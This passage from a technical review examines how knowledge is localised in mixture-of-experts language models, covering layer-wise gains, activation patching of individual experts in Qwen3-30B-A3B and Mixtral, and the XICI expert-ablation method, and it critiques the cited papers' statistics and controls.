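Li, Wang and colleagues also claim that mixture-of-experts models process knowledge in a distinctive sequence. In their account, early layers of Qwen1.5-MoE extract basic features, middle layers screen the experts, and late layers refine the answer. They call this "mid-activation, late-amplification". The evidence is how the total feed-forward gain divides between the stages:

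| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, first set of figures | 6.1% | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, second set of figures | 7.6% | 41.7% | 50.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 14.9% | 37.5% | 47.6% |
| OLMoE | 35.3% | 52.2% | 12.5% |

The paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for Qwen1.5-MoE. That model's early stage is layers 1 to 13, its middle stage is layers 14 to 19, and its late stage is layers 20 to 24. In the last three rows, the early share is what remains after subtracting the middle and late shares.

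Nearly all of the gain in Qwen1.5-MoE comes in the second half of the model. But the dense Qwen model also gets most of its gain from the middle and late stages, at 85% compared with about 92% for the mixture-of-experts model. Other dense models show late gains too. Most of the neurons that Dai and colleagues found were in BERT's top layers, and in both of Yu and Ananiadou's dense models, the ten highest-scoring layers for each type of knowledge were all deep.

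The OLMoE figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Only 12.5% of its gain supposedly comes after layer 12, but its average peak in the table is at layer 13.53. Across the five relations in the paper's main table, 19 of the 25 entries in OLMoE's lists of top experts are also from after layer 12.

Li, Wang and colleagues also report that the late layers of Qwen1.5-MoE gain 1.45 each, compared with 0.68 for layers 25 to 32 of Qwen1.5-7B. At 1.45 each, the five late layers would gain 7.25, which is nearly the model's entire feed-forward gain rather than half of it. But their stage total for these layers is 3.57, or 0.71 per layer. The dense model's stage total is 3.25 over eight layers, or 0.41 per layer. By these totals, the late layers of the mixture-of-experts model still gain about 1.7 times as much each, but again there are fewer of them and the two totals are similar.

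The text also cites where the gains peak, at 87.8% of the depth of Qwen1.5-MoE and 90.2% of that of Qwen1.5-7B, as evidence that mixture-of-experts models concentrate their processing earlier. The table also lists 90.2% for Qwen1.5-7B, but it gives the peak layer as 27.08, which is 84.6% of the model's 32 layers. Dividing by 30 gives roughly the printed figure, so someone may have used the wrong number of layers. With the correct percentage, the two Qwen models peak at practically the same relative depth, 84.6% for Qwen1.5-7B and 84.8% for Qwen1.5-MoE. The earliest peak among the six models, at 77.6%, is in Llama-7B, a dense model.

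Mixtral and Mistral also both peak sharply at layer 28 and then fall off. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest this might come from how the models were initialised. If so, the position of the peak may depend more on a model's origin than on whether it uses experts.

Even accurate stage shares couldn't show that the middle layers screen experts. Every expert layer has a router that selects experts, in layer 2 just as in layer 16. The log-probability gain measures how much a layer's output favours the answer if the model stops there, so an early layer should score low whether it selects experts for later layers, identifies "Canada" as a country, or does nothing useful. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing what an early layer adds to the stream and checking which experts run afterwards.

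## Restoring one expert's output to test whether it carries a fact

The scores in the previous section mostly come from undisturbed runs of the model. A more direct experiment is to damage a run so that the model loses the fact, restore one component's output from the undamaged run, and measure how much of the answer returns. This is called activation patching, or often causal tracing when the damage is random noise added to part of the prompt. Lu and colleagues use it on individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral.

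### Causal tracing in a dense model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing on dense models such as GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the answer is "Seattle". They run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they save the vectors that the model computes at every layer and token.
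2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The rest of the prompt is intact, but the model loses much of the information about which landmark it concerns.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but overwrite one vector, at one layer and token, with its clean value. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

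Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of these points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring the stream in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model is about to make its prediction there.

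Meng and colleagues also published CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record has a subject, a prompt about one of its properties, the true answer and a false one. Meng and colleagues used the false answers to test whether they could rewrite a model's facts. Lu and colleagues compare the false answers with the true ones.

### From a whole layer to one expert

In a mixture-of-experts model, restoring a layer's feed-forward output restores the combined output of several experts, eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Lu and colleagues therefore add a second stage:

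1. Run a CounterFact prompt, such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", and record the logit of the true answer ("Virginia") minus the logit of the false one ("Milan"). Call this difference $\Delta$.
2. Add noise to the subject's embeddings, at the same scale as Meng and colleagues, and record the new $\Delta$.
3. Repeat the noised run, replacing the output of one expert layer at the last position with its clean output. Do this for every layer, and choose the layer that restores most of the difference.
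4. In the chosen layer, repeat the noised run again, restoring the output of only one expert at a time.

The rescue is the amount by which the patch raises the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{Rescue} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

In the last step, the patch is the difference between what the expert added in the two runs:

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

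Here $c_e$ is the expert's output multiplied by its gate weight, or zero if the router didn't select it in that run. The experimenter adds $\delta_e$ to the layer's output in the noised run. The layer's other experts keep their outputs and gate weights from that run, and the router doesn't select a replacement. The patch adds the expert's full gate-weighted clean output if the router selected it only in the clean run, and removes its gate-weighted noised output if the router selected it only in the noised run.

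An expert could have a high rescue simply because any expert in that layer would. Specificity corrects for this by subtracting the average rescue of other experts $r$ that the router selected in the clean run of the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Spec} = \mathrm{Rescue}(e^\star) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \mathrm{Rescue}(r)$$

Suppose the logit of "Ottawa" is 5.0 above that of "Milan" in the clean run, and 1.0 below it when noise is added to "Canada", so the difference drops by 6.0. The layer selects experts A, B and C in both runs. A's output adds 0.8 to the difference in the clean run and 0.3 in the noised run, so restoring A rescues 0.5 if the outputs of later layers don't change. If restoring B rescues 0.1 and restoring C rescues nothing, these two controls average 0.05, and A's specificity is 0.45. Restoring the whole layer rescues 0.6. A therefore accounts for most of the layer's rescue,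 but only a twelfth of the drop.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) scores experts without using a corrupted prompt. It shifts router scores by 1 and measures how far the model's predictions move. This detects an expert's influence on the output, but not whether that influence favours the right answer.

### Choosing an expert without fooling yourself

Qwen3-30B-A3B has over 6,000 experts, so a few will score well on any small set of prompts by luck. To guard against this, Lu and colleagues split their 256 prompts per model in half, choosing the layer and the expert on 128 discovery prompts and reporting results on 128 validation prompts. In Mixtral, layer 19 had the highest rescue on the discovery prompts, but layer 21 did slightly better on validation (0.496, against 0.457 for layer 19). Lu and colleagues therefore describe layer 19 as part of a broader band of middle layers rather than as a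 special layer.

An expert could also have a high average rescue because the router selected it on just one or two prompts where it happened to help. To be a candidate, an expert must therefore run on at least 64 of the 128 discovery prompts. The candidate with the highest average rescue is chosen. This is a sensible use of routing frequency because it only decides which experts to test. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese object to going further and treating routing statistics as evidence of what intervening on an expert would do.

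However, the threshold excludes specialists. An expert that runs only on questions about languages could be essential to answering them and still not qualify. The threshold is also much stricter for Mixtral. Its router makes 256 selections over the discovery prompts (two on each) and chose the winning expert 91 times, so at most two other experts could have qualified, compared with up to 14 others in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

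The prompts are also selected. Both answers must be single tokens, the clean run must favour the true answer by at least 1.0, and the noise must reduce this lead by at least 0.5. Lu and colleagues went through 390 shuffled records for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 581 for Mixtral to find 256 suitable ones for each model.

### Expert 69 in Qwen3-30B-A3B

These are the main results on the validation prompts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

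| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44, expert 69 | Mixtral, layer 19, expert 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue from the whole layer | +0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | +0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
| Rescue from the expert | +0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | +0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
| Specificity | +0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |
| Prompts on which it ran in the clean run | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounts for 51.4% of the layer's rescue. Among the experts selected in the clean run, it had the highest rescue on 53 of the 115 prompts where Lu and colleagues could rank them, compared with about 14 by chance. The other selected experts rescue little individually. The controls average 0.063, and seven experts at 0.063 plus expert 69 at 0.463 comes to 0.904, almost exactly the rescue of the layer. (The match is partly luck, since experts that ran only in the noised run also affect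 the total.)

The result doesn't depend much on the choice of prompts. With looser filters and a larger set, the specificity was still 0.380, averaged over 130 comparisons on validation prompts from outside the original 256. When whole relations were held out while choosing the expert, expert 69 was chosen every time.

An expert with a larger gate weight or a longer output vector will usually move the logits more, whatever the content. To test whether this explains expert 69's effect, Lu and colleagues compared it with the selected expert whose gate weight was closest, and expert 69 still rescued 0.459 more. When they shortened the longer of the two patches to match the other's length, the advantage fell to 0.188. They conclude that gate weight and patch length do not explain the result, but about 60% of the advantage disappears when the lengths are equal. The remaining advantage shows that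 the direction of expert 69's output matters too. It's also debatable whether length is a confounder, since an expert that writes a longer vector in a useful direction contributes more.

The difference between the true and false answers' logits can also rise because the false answer's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that this can happen when a patch only damages the model, because a corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability and any disruption lowers it. In this experiment, the true answer's logit rose by 0.394 and the false answer's fell by only 0.069, so most of the increase in the difference came from the true answer.

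The most convincing control uses a patch from the wrong fact. If expert 69 improved answers in general, its patch from a prompt about Virginia should also help with a prompt about someone's native language. Lu and colleagues shuffled the patches between prompts and found an average rescue of −0.032. This rules out a general-purpose boost, but not a boost for a broad class of answers, because most shuffled patches must come from a different relation (no relation makes up more than 21 of the 256 prompts). *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports attention heads in dense models that promote plausible answers to a relation almost regardless of the subject. A stricter test would swap patches only between prompts about the same relation.

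The breakdown by relation suggests that expert 69 mostly helps with places:

| Relation | Prompts | Rescue from expert 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | 5 | +1.387 |
| Administrative location | 6 | +1.240 |
| Country | 6 | +1.073 |
| Headquarters | 5 | +1.012 |
| Citizenship | 9 | +0.826 |
| Native language | 12 | +0.427 |
| Position played in a sport | 6 | +0.042 |
| Genre | 7 | +0.018 |

The groups are small, but the difference between locations and genres is large, and the average of 0.463 does not show it. An expert that helps produce place names would be quite different from one that holds many kinds of facts.

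### How much of the answer comes back

A rescue of 0.463 multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 1.6, but this is small compared with the damage from the noise. Lu and colleagues repeated the test at four noise levels. At the standard level, noise lowered the logit difference by 5.7 on average, so restoring layer 44 recovers about 16% of the loss and restoring expert 69 recovers about 8%. The expert's share was about 8% at all four levels, although the drop ranged from 1.3 to 6.0.

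Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, routinely divide the rescue by the drop, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Doing the same here would have shown more clearly than the 51.4% figure that the effect is modest.

Restoring expert 69 improved the rank of the true answer on 65.6% of prompts, but never brought it to first place. But rank is a crude measure when many components each contribute a little, because it counts only the contribution that finally changes the order. The filters also require only that the true answer rank above the false one in the clean run, not that it rank first.

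Some effects may also be too small for the measurements to detect. On 26 of the 128 prompts, the rescue from expert 69 is exactly zero, though the expert was absent from only 12 clean runs. Lu and colleagues point out that these numbers need not match, since the noised run may select different experts, but that could only reduce the number of zeros below 12. At least 14 zeros must therefore come from prompts on which the expert did run, most likely because the software rounded the logits coarsely and small changes vanished.

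### Mixtral and the pair of experts

Restoring layer 19 in Mixtral also brings back part of the preference for the true answer, but expert 6, which did best on the discovery prompts, does worse than the controls. Restoring the layer gives similar results in the two models despite this difference, so restoring a layer successfully does not show that one expert is responsible.

The specificity of −0.175 makes expert 6 look worse than it is, because it includes 45 prompts on which expert 6 didn't run in the clean run and so had no clean output to restore, while the other selected expert did. These prompts account for about 70% of the shortfall. On the 83 prompts where expert 6 did run, it falls only 0.081 behind the other selected expert, or 0.062 with patches of equal length. With the looser filters, the confidence interval for its specificity on new prompts includes zero (−0.280 to +0.014).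 The evidence therefore suggests that expert 6 is unremarkable rather than unusually bad.

The expert that contributes most to recalling the fact may also vary from prompt to prompt. Testing the same expert on every prompt can't distinguish this from two experts always contributing equally.

Lu and colleagues next restored both experts that the router had selected in the clean run. The rescue was 0.461, about the same as when they restored the whole layer, and 0.303 higher than for eight random pairs from the layer's eight experts. They take this as evidence that the contribution comes from the selected set rather than from a single expert.

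This comparison is less informative than it looks. Of the 27 other possible pairs, 15 contain neither of the experts that ran in the clean run. Restoring an expert that ran in neither run changes nothing, and restoring one that ran only in the noised run deletes its output. If the experts' effects add up, the other pairs should average roughly 0.11, and the selected pair should beat that average by about 0.35. We'd expect a gap of this size in any layer with the same total rescue, however the two experts share it.

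On 70 prompts, the noise changed which experts ran. For these prompts, Lu and colleagues made a stricter comparison by drawing the alternative pairs only from experts that ran in at least one of the two runs. The selected pair still did better by 0.176. But each alternative pair must include an expert that was absent from the clean run, so the selected pair has a built-in advantage here too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the two experts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

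They suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B may have a standout expert because it divides each layer into 128 experts instead of eight, so each can have a narrower role. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, their tokenizers and the prompts that passed the filters, and comparing two models can't show which difference is responsible. The frequency threshold's stricter effect on Mixtral could also be part of the reason.

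### What the noise and the false answer leave open

The choice of corruption can change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers that was 2 to 5 times as high as the peak from swapping. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training and disrupts its normal workings. The concern is greater in a mixture-of-experts model, because the disruption extends to routing. The 70 prompts with altered routing are more than half of Mixtral's validation set. Lu and colleagues did not test swapped subjects. (Bandarkar and colleagues avoid artificial corruption by comparing a model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question.)

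Heimersheim and Nanda explain that restoring a component's clean output tests whether that output is enough to bring back the behaviour, not whether the model needs it. If either of two experts could supply "Ottawa" alone, restoring either one would bring back the answer, but removing just one from a clean run would have little effect. To test necessity, a researcher could put expert 69's noised output into the clean run and measure how much of the preference for the true answer disappears.

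Comparing the answer with one false alternative per prompt is a weak test of knowledge, because an expert that promotes American places in general would also raise "Virginia" relative to "Milan". Using "Maryland" as the alternative would make the test much harder. In this example the answer is also part of the subject's name, so the model could copy it.

Many CounterFact prompts have shortcuts of this kind. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) examined the 1,209 records that Meng and colleagues had used because GPT-2 XL answers them correctly. It judged that the model probably answers 510 of them from surface cues, such as guessing a person's country from their name, and is unlikely to have memorised 365 because their subjects are obscure. The study then traced guesses and well-established facts separately. For facts, the feed-forward layers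 that mattered most were in the middle of the model, at the subject's last token. For guesses, late layers at the last position of the prompt mattered most, and these layers had a much smaller effect on facts.

Layer 44 of 48 at the last position is a late site of this kind. Expert 69 could therefore be helping Qwen3-30B-A3B make educated guesses about places rather than recall facts, though Saynova and colleagues studied dense models and their pattern may not carry over. Running the protocol separately on prompts without shortcuts would help distinguish the two.

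Even if the model does recall the fact, the experiment wouldn't show where it is stored, because restoring an expert in layer 44 can also restore information that earlier layers retrieved. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that in dense models, early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject at the subject's position, and attention heads later carry the relevant one to the end of the prompt.

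Meng and colleagues tested storage more directly by changing the weights of a feed-forward layer to insert a new fact. This worked best when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, which matched their tracing results. But tracing and editing results don't reliably match. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between causality-based localization and knowledge editing, and Saynova and colleagues treat tracing and editing as ways to answer different questions. Lu and colleagues changed no weights and restored experts only at the last position, so their candidates would not have included an expert that retrieved the fact while the model was processing "Canada".

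## Finding experts by comparing correct and incorrect answers

Lu and colleagues made their models fail by adding noise to the prompt, while Bandarkar and colleagues use failures that happen without added noise. For example, a model might answer a question correctly in English, French and German but incorrectly in Hindi, Swahili and Thai. In their method, XICI, Bandarkar and colleagues ask one factual question in many languages, split the languages by whether the answer was correct, and look for experts that the router uses more in the correct group. They then silence those experts and ask the question again.

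Routing differs between languages for many reasons unrelated to the fact. Most of the steps in XICI are meant to filter out these differences.

### How routing differs between languages

To compare routing in two languages, researchers average over many tokens to get each expert's share of the routing, then calculate how far apart the two sets of shares are. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

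$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(P) + H(Q)\big), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_n P_n \log_2 P_n$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the experts' shares in the two languages, and $H$ is the entropy, which is low when a few experts get most of the weight. Suppose one language splits its weight equally between experts A and B, and another between B and C. Each split has an entropy of 1. Their average gives A, B and C shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.5, so the divergence is 0.5. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if the languages had no experts in common.

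*Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) averages the shares over all of a language's documents before comparing. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare each sentence with its English translation. They adjust for entropy because it falls from early to late layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and three other models, they found routing differs most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for pairs of English, Chinese and Arabic.

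Routing in the middle layers also depends on how well the model understands the language. The more a language's routing diverges from that of English, the worse the model's reading comprehension in that language tends to be. The correlation is between −0.80 and −0.95 in the middle layers of OLMoE, and between −0.40 and −0.60 in those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In Bambara, where the models barely do better than guessing, the divergence stays high in every layer. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *SARA* that routers often send tokens from low-resource languages (those with little training text) to different experts from the ones that high-resource languages mostly use.

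The relationship seems to be causal. When Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues pushed the routers towards middle-layer experts that run often on English maths or medical text, performance on maths and medical questions in other languages rose by 1–2%. Similar interventions outside the middle layers lowered performance.

This is a problem for XICI because the correct group will usually contain the languages the model handles best, and these languages share experts whatever the question is about.

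### From one question to a list of experts

Bandarkar and colleagues deal with one question at a time:

1. For each language, average each expert's gate weight over the whole sequence, including the generated answer. An expert counts as zero on tokens for which the router doesn't select it. Translations differ in length and word order, so there is no simple way to compare them token by token.
2. Leave out the layers at both ends of the model, where routing depends most on the language. They drop five expert layers at each end of GLM-4.5-Air and six at each end of Qwen3-30B-A3B, having looked at graphs of how routing diverges between languages.
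3. Exclude "generalist" experts, which are useful for many facts at once. Depending on the model and dataset, this removes between 240 and 316 experts.
4. Subtract each expert's average in that language, so that experts for French or English don't look like experts for the fact.
5. Use a one-tailed Mann–Whitney test to check whether what remains tends to be higher in the correct languages.
6. Require the median in the correct languages to exceed the median in the incorrect ones by at least 0.01 for GLM-4.5-Air or 0.005 for Qwen3-30B-A3B.
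7. Keep at most 25 experts, ranking them by both the test statistic and the size of the difference.

If $\bar g_n(i, \lambda)$ is expert $n$'s average gate weight for question $i$ in language $\lambda$, and the dataset has $N$ questions, the fourth step calculates

$$\Delta_n(i, \lambda) = \bar g_n(i, \lambda) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \bar g_n(j, \lambda)$$

As an example with invented numbers, take the question of which lake is the largest to lie entirely within Canada (Great Bear Lake), and two experts, A and B:

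| Language | Answer | A, average gate weight | A, after subtraction | B, average gate weight | B, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | correct | 0.030 | +0.020 | 0.041 | −0.001 |
| French | correct | 0.034 | +0.018 | 0.045 | +0.001 |
| German | correct | 0.027 | +0.015 | 0.038 | −0.002 |
| Hindi | wrong | 0.012 | +0.002 | 0.006 | +0.002 |
| Swahili | wrong | 0.009 | +0.001 | 0.002 | −0.003 |
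| Thai | wrong | 0.006 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The subtraction removes all of B's apparent advantage as a candidate, because B runs just as often on any question in a European language.

The Mann–Whitney test pairs every correct language with every incorrect one and counts the pairs in which the correct language has the higher value. This count, U, is 9 out of 9 for A and 4 out of 9 for B, while chance would give 4.5 on average. The test uses only the order of the values, so one extreme value can't decide the result. It is one-tailed because the aim is to find only experts that run more when the answer is correct.

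The test ignores the size of the differences, so A would get the same U if they were all a hundred times smaller. For this reason, the method also sets a threshold on the medians. A's medians are 0.018 and 0.001, so it passes easily. The published thresholds are fairly high. Gate weights in both models sum to 1 over 128 experts, an average of 0.0078 per expert, and an expert in GLM-4.5-Air has to gain more than that to qualify.

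The thresholds are a matter of judgment. Bandarkar and colleagues tried five values from 0.001 to 0.05 and chose according to how many experts passed. At low values, so many experts passed that the researchers often had to rely on the cap, which they call inelegant.

### Why the test alone is not enough

Excluding twelve layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B leaves 36 layers of 128 experts, or 4,608 experts to test for every question. At a significance level of 5%, about 230 would pass by chance even if none had anything to do with the answer. Excluding the generalists first lowers this by only about 15. The test alone would therefore produce a long list of "knowledge experts" for any question.

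The usual remedy is a stricter significance level, but this doesn't work with few languages. One of the datasets has 12 languages. If the model answers correctly in six of them, there are 924 ways to choose which six, so an unrelated expert has a 1 in 924 chance of separating the groups perfectly. Among 4,608 experts, about five would do so by luck, and no expert can score better than that. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of false discoveries, would accept no experts at the 5% level unless about 100 of them separated the languages perfectly. If the model is correct in only one language, an unrelated expert has a 1 in 12 chance of a perfect score, so no expert can pass a 5% test.

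Testing more languages makes a perfect separation by chance much less likely. With 31 languages split about evenly, the probability is about one in 300 million.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the stated basis for the ranking in the last step, but keeping only the 25 best experts limits the number of false discoveries, not their share of the list. If 40 experts pass and all are false discoveries, the list still contains 25 false discoveries. Bandarkar and colleagues describe the 25-expert cap as unnecessary for most questions, which seems inconsistent with their averages, since one dataset averages 24.0 experts per question. An average so close to the maximum suggests that the cap limited the list for most questions in that dataset.

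Researchers could measure the false discoveries directly by shuffling which languages count as correct and repeating the same steps. Any experts that pass after the shuffle do so by chance. Bandarkar and colleagues instead silence the experts to show that they matter.

### The questions

The questions come from three datasets:

| Dataset | Languages | Inconsistent questions, GLM-4.5-Air | With experts found | Inconsistent questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B | With experts found |
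|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 12 | 202 | 134 | 156 | 99 |
| MultiLoKo | 31 | 158 | 125 | 139 | 102 |
| Global MMLU, prehistory | 42 | 122 | 122 | 124 | 124 |

A question is inconsistent if the model answers it correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. As expected statistically, the share of these questions with at least one identified expert rises with the number of languages, from about two thirds to 100%.

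The prehistory questions were originally multiple choice. Bandarkar and colleagues removed the options and kept the 150 of 324 questions that still had one clear answer. The models had to reply in a few words, in the language of the question. They could not write out their reasoning first, because hundreds of reasoning tokens would dominate the routing averages.

For ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, Qwen3-30B-A3B graded the answers that did not match the reference exactly. Bandarkar and colleagues saw no sign that it graded some languages less reliably, but they assume it is less reliable in low-resource languages. Grading mistakes would put languages in the wrong group.

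### Silencing the experts

For each question, Bandarkar and colleagues silenced all the identified experts at once and let the router select replacements. They silenced an average of 20.4 experts per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 16.7 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They compared this with silencing the experts identified for a different question, and with silencing the same number of random experts from the layers they had searched.

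| Experts silenced | GLM-4.5-Air, correct answers lost | GLM-4.5-Air, wrong answers corrected | Qwen3-30B-A3B, correct answers lost | Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Identified for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

This is a large effect for about 20 of some 6,000 experts, and the comparisons make it convincing. If losing any 20 experts broke the model, removing the random set would have done similar damage. If XICI picked experts that help with facts in general, removing the experts it picked for another question would have too.

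According to the abstract, the model no longer answers correctly in "over 40% of cases". A case is one question in one language, and the two models together lose 43% of the cases they originally got right. The share of questions lost in every language is smaller, at 18% for GLM-4.5-Air (69 of 381) and 12% for Qwen3-30B-A3B (38 of 325). Wrong answers outnumber correct ones in these sets, so correcting even 4% of them offsets some of the loss. Overall, GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy on these questions fell from about 36% to 21%.

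One of the three datasets is entirely about prehistory, so the comparison with another question's experts can test whether the identified experts are just experts on a broad topic. The same concern applied to the shuffled patches for expert 69. On this dataset, GLM-4.5-Air lost 8.0% of its correct answers when the intervention targeted another question's experts, compared with 4.8% for random experts and 47.5% for the question's own. If the questions were shuffled within each dataset, as the separate results suggest, few of the identified experts are general experts on prehistory.

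Neither comparison controls for how heavily the router used the experts before they were silenced. XICI selects experts partly because the router uses them heavily on the question, while a random expert is inactive most of the time. GLM-4.5-Air makes 360 expert selections per token, and silencing 20 random experts would change only one or two of them on average. Silencing the identified experts probably changes many more. A fairer comparison would silence experts that the router uses just as heavily on the question, but equally in languages where the model answers correctly and languages where it doesn't. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gap between 48% and 5% comes from choosing experts linked to correct answers and how much from choosing heavily used ones.

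The results table also doesn't include versions of XICI with a step left out, so we can't tell whether subtracting the language averages, say, makes much difference. Bandarkar and colleagues did vary the cap, from 5 to 65, for GLM-4.5-Air on MultiLoKo. Raising the cap beyond 25 silenced more experts but caused the model to lose hardly any more correct answers.

They report that most experts identified for a question are unique to it and that the experts are spread widely over the layers, with somewhat more in layers 26 to 40 of GLM-4.5-Air. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it sounds. If XICI picked experts at random, about half of those picked for a prehistory question in GLM-4.5-Air would still be unique to that question within its dataset. For a MultiLoKo question in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 80% would be.

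### Recall or comprehension

A model can fail in Swahili because it doesn't retrieve the fact or because it misunderstands the question. Subtracting the language's average corrects for Swahili being harder overall, but not for one question being especially hard in Swahili, perhaps because it contains a rare name. In that case, the experts that run more in the languages where the model answers correctly could be the ones that interpret the name. Silencing them would also make the answer wrong, so the ablation can't distinguish the two explanations.

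Bandarkar and colleagues accept part of this, since they don't claim that the experts they find store the fact. They also say that translations needn't be perfect, because syntactic errors that leave the meaning intact add useful variation. Such errors do help produce a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, but variation from clumsy translations is the most likely to reflect whether the model understood the question.

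Better evidence comes from an experiment they ran for a different purpose, which was to find out whether the variants have to be in different languages. They used the English MultiLoKo questions and ten English paraphrases of each, which should vary much less in how hard they are to understand than versions in different languages.

| | GLM-4.5-Air, paraphrases | GLM-4.5-Air, translations | Qwen3-30B-A3B, paraphrases | Qwen3-30B-A3B, translations |
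|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants per question | 11 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| Questions with mixed results, of 250 | 76 | 158 | 125 | 139 |
| Questions with experts found | 47 | 125 | 56 | 102 |
| Average experts found | 9.7 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Correct answers lost | 34.5% | 50.1% | 18.2% | 34.5% |

Silencing the experts found from paraphrases still eliminated a substantial share of the correct answers, so XICI doesn't depend entirely on poor comprehension of some languages. But the effect is smaller than with translations, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B only about half as large, even though the number of experts silenced per question is about the same. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to less variation between paraphrases and to the smaller number of variants, which gives the test less power. The second reason is plausible, since a list based on 11 variants should contain more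 false discoveries. These results also can't rule out the possibility that translations pick up experts for comprehension as well as recall.

A model can also fail after recalling the right answer. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Multilinguality* that multilingual models encode knowledge in a language-independent form through most layers and switch to language-specific forms only in the final ones. They identify this switch as a main source of inconsistent answers. If a model is asked a question in Thai and retrieves Great Bear Lake but fails to put it into Thai, its middle layers may look much the same as in a language where it answers correctly. XICI would then find little, because it leaves out the final layers.

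### The answer as part of the average

The averages in the first step include the tokens of the generated answer, which contains some version of "Great Bear Lake" only in the languages where the model is correct. An expert that merely processes words for lakes or bears after the model has produced them could therefore look like an expert for the fact.

This could easily be enough to pass the threshold. Suppose the question has 20 tokens and the answer has 5, and an expert runs only on the correct answer's tokens, with a gate weight of 0.125. Its average over the 25 tokens is 0.025, well above the 0.01 threshold for GLM-4.5-Air. Routing does vary a lot between tokens. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues note that it varies more than the residual stream does, depending on factors such as part of speech and token type, and give this as a reason to average over whole sentences.

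Asking for short answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the questions are short too. Silencing the experts doesn't show whether they retrieved the fact either. An expert that runs only after the model has written "Great" can't have retrieved the fact at the start of the answer, but silencing it could still spoil the rest of the name. A simple check would be to average over the question's tokens alone.

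In a brief experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues raised the identified experts' router scores in every language, hoping to recover the fact in the languages where the model had failed, but this didn't help. They attribute this to the experts needing information from earlier layers that is missing in those languages. The result is also consistent with the experts only processing the answer after the model has produced it, in which case running them more often would not help the model produce it.

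### Facts the model knows in every language

XICI needs some incorrect answers, so it can't be used on a fact that the model gets right in every language. This excluded none of the 250 MultiLoKo questions, since neither model answered any of them correctly in all 31 languages. But those questions are hard, and an easier one such as "What is the capital of Canada?" may well have no incorrect answers to compare, at least in languages that the model handles well.

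Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to relatively brittle knowledge. They found that silencing experts was markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages, and suggest that such knowledge may be more robust. Having few incorrect answers to compare also weakens the statistical test, so some of the expert lists for these questions may be worse. The results therefore don't establish that well-known facts depend on as few experts as the facts in these experiments.

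They also argue that the ablation may greatly underestimate how many important experts XICI identifies. Silencing experts sometimes turns a wrong answer into a correct one, which they take as a sign that the model can reach an answer by another route. If so, some correct answers may survive because the model has another route to them, even though the silenced experts had been supplying them. This is reasonable, but silencing random experts corrects wrong answers at almost the same rate, and 1–2% of answers change between runs anyway. The corrected answers are therefore weak evidence of how often another route preserves an answer that was already correct.

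## Splitting a router score into contributions from earlier layers

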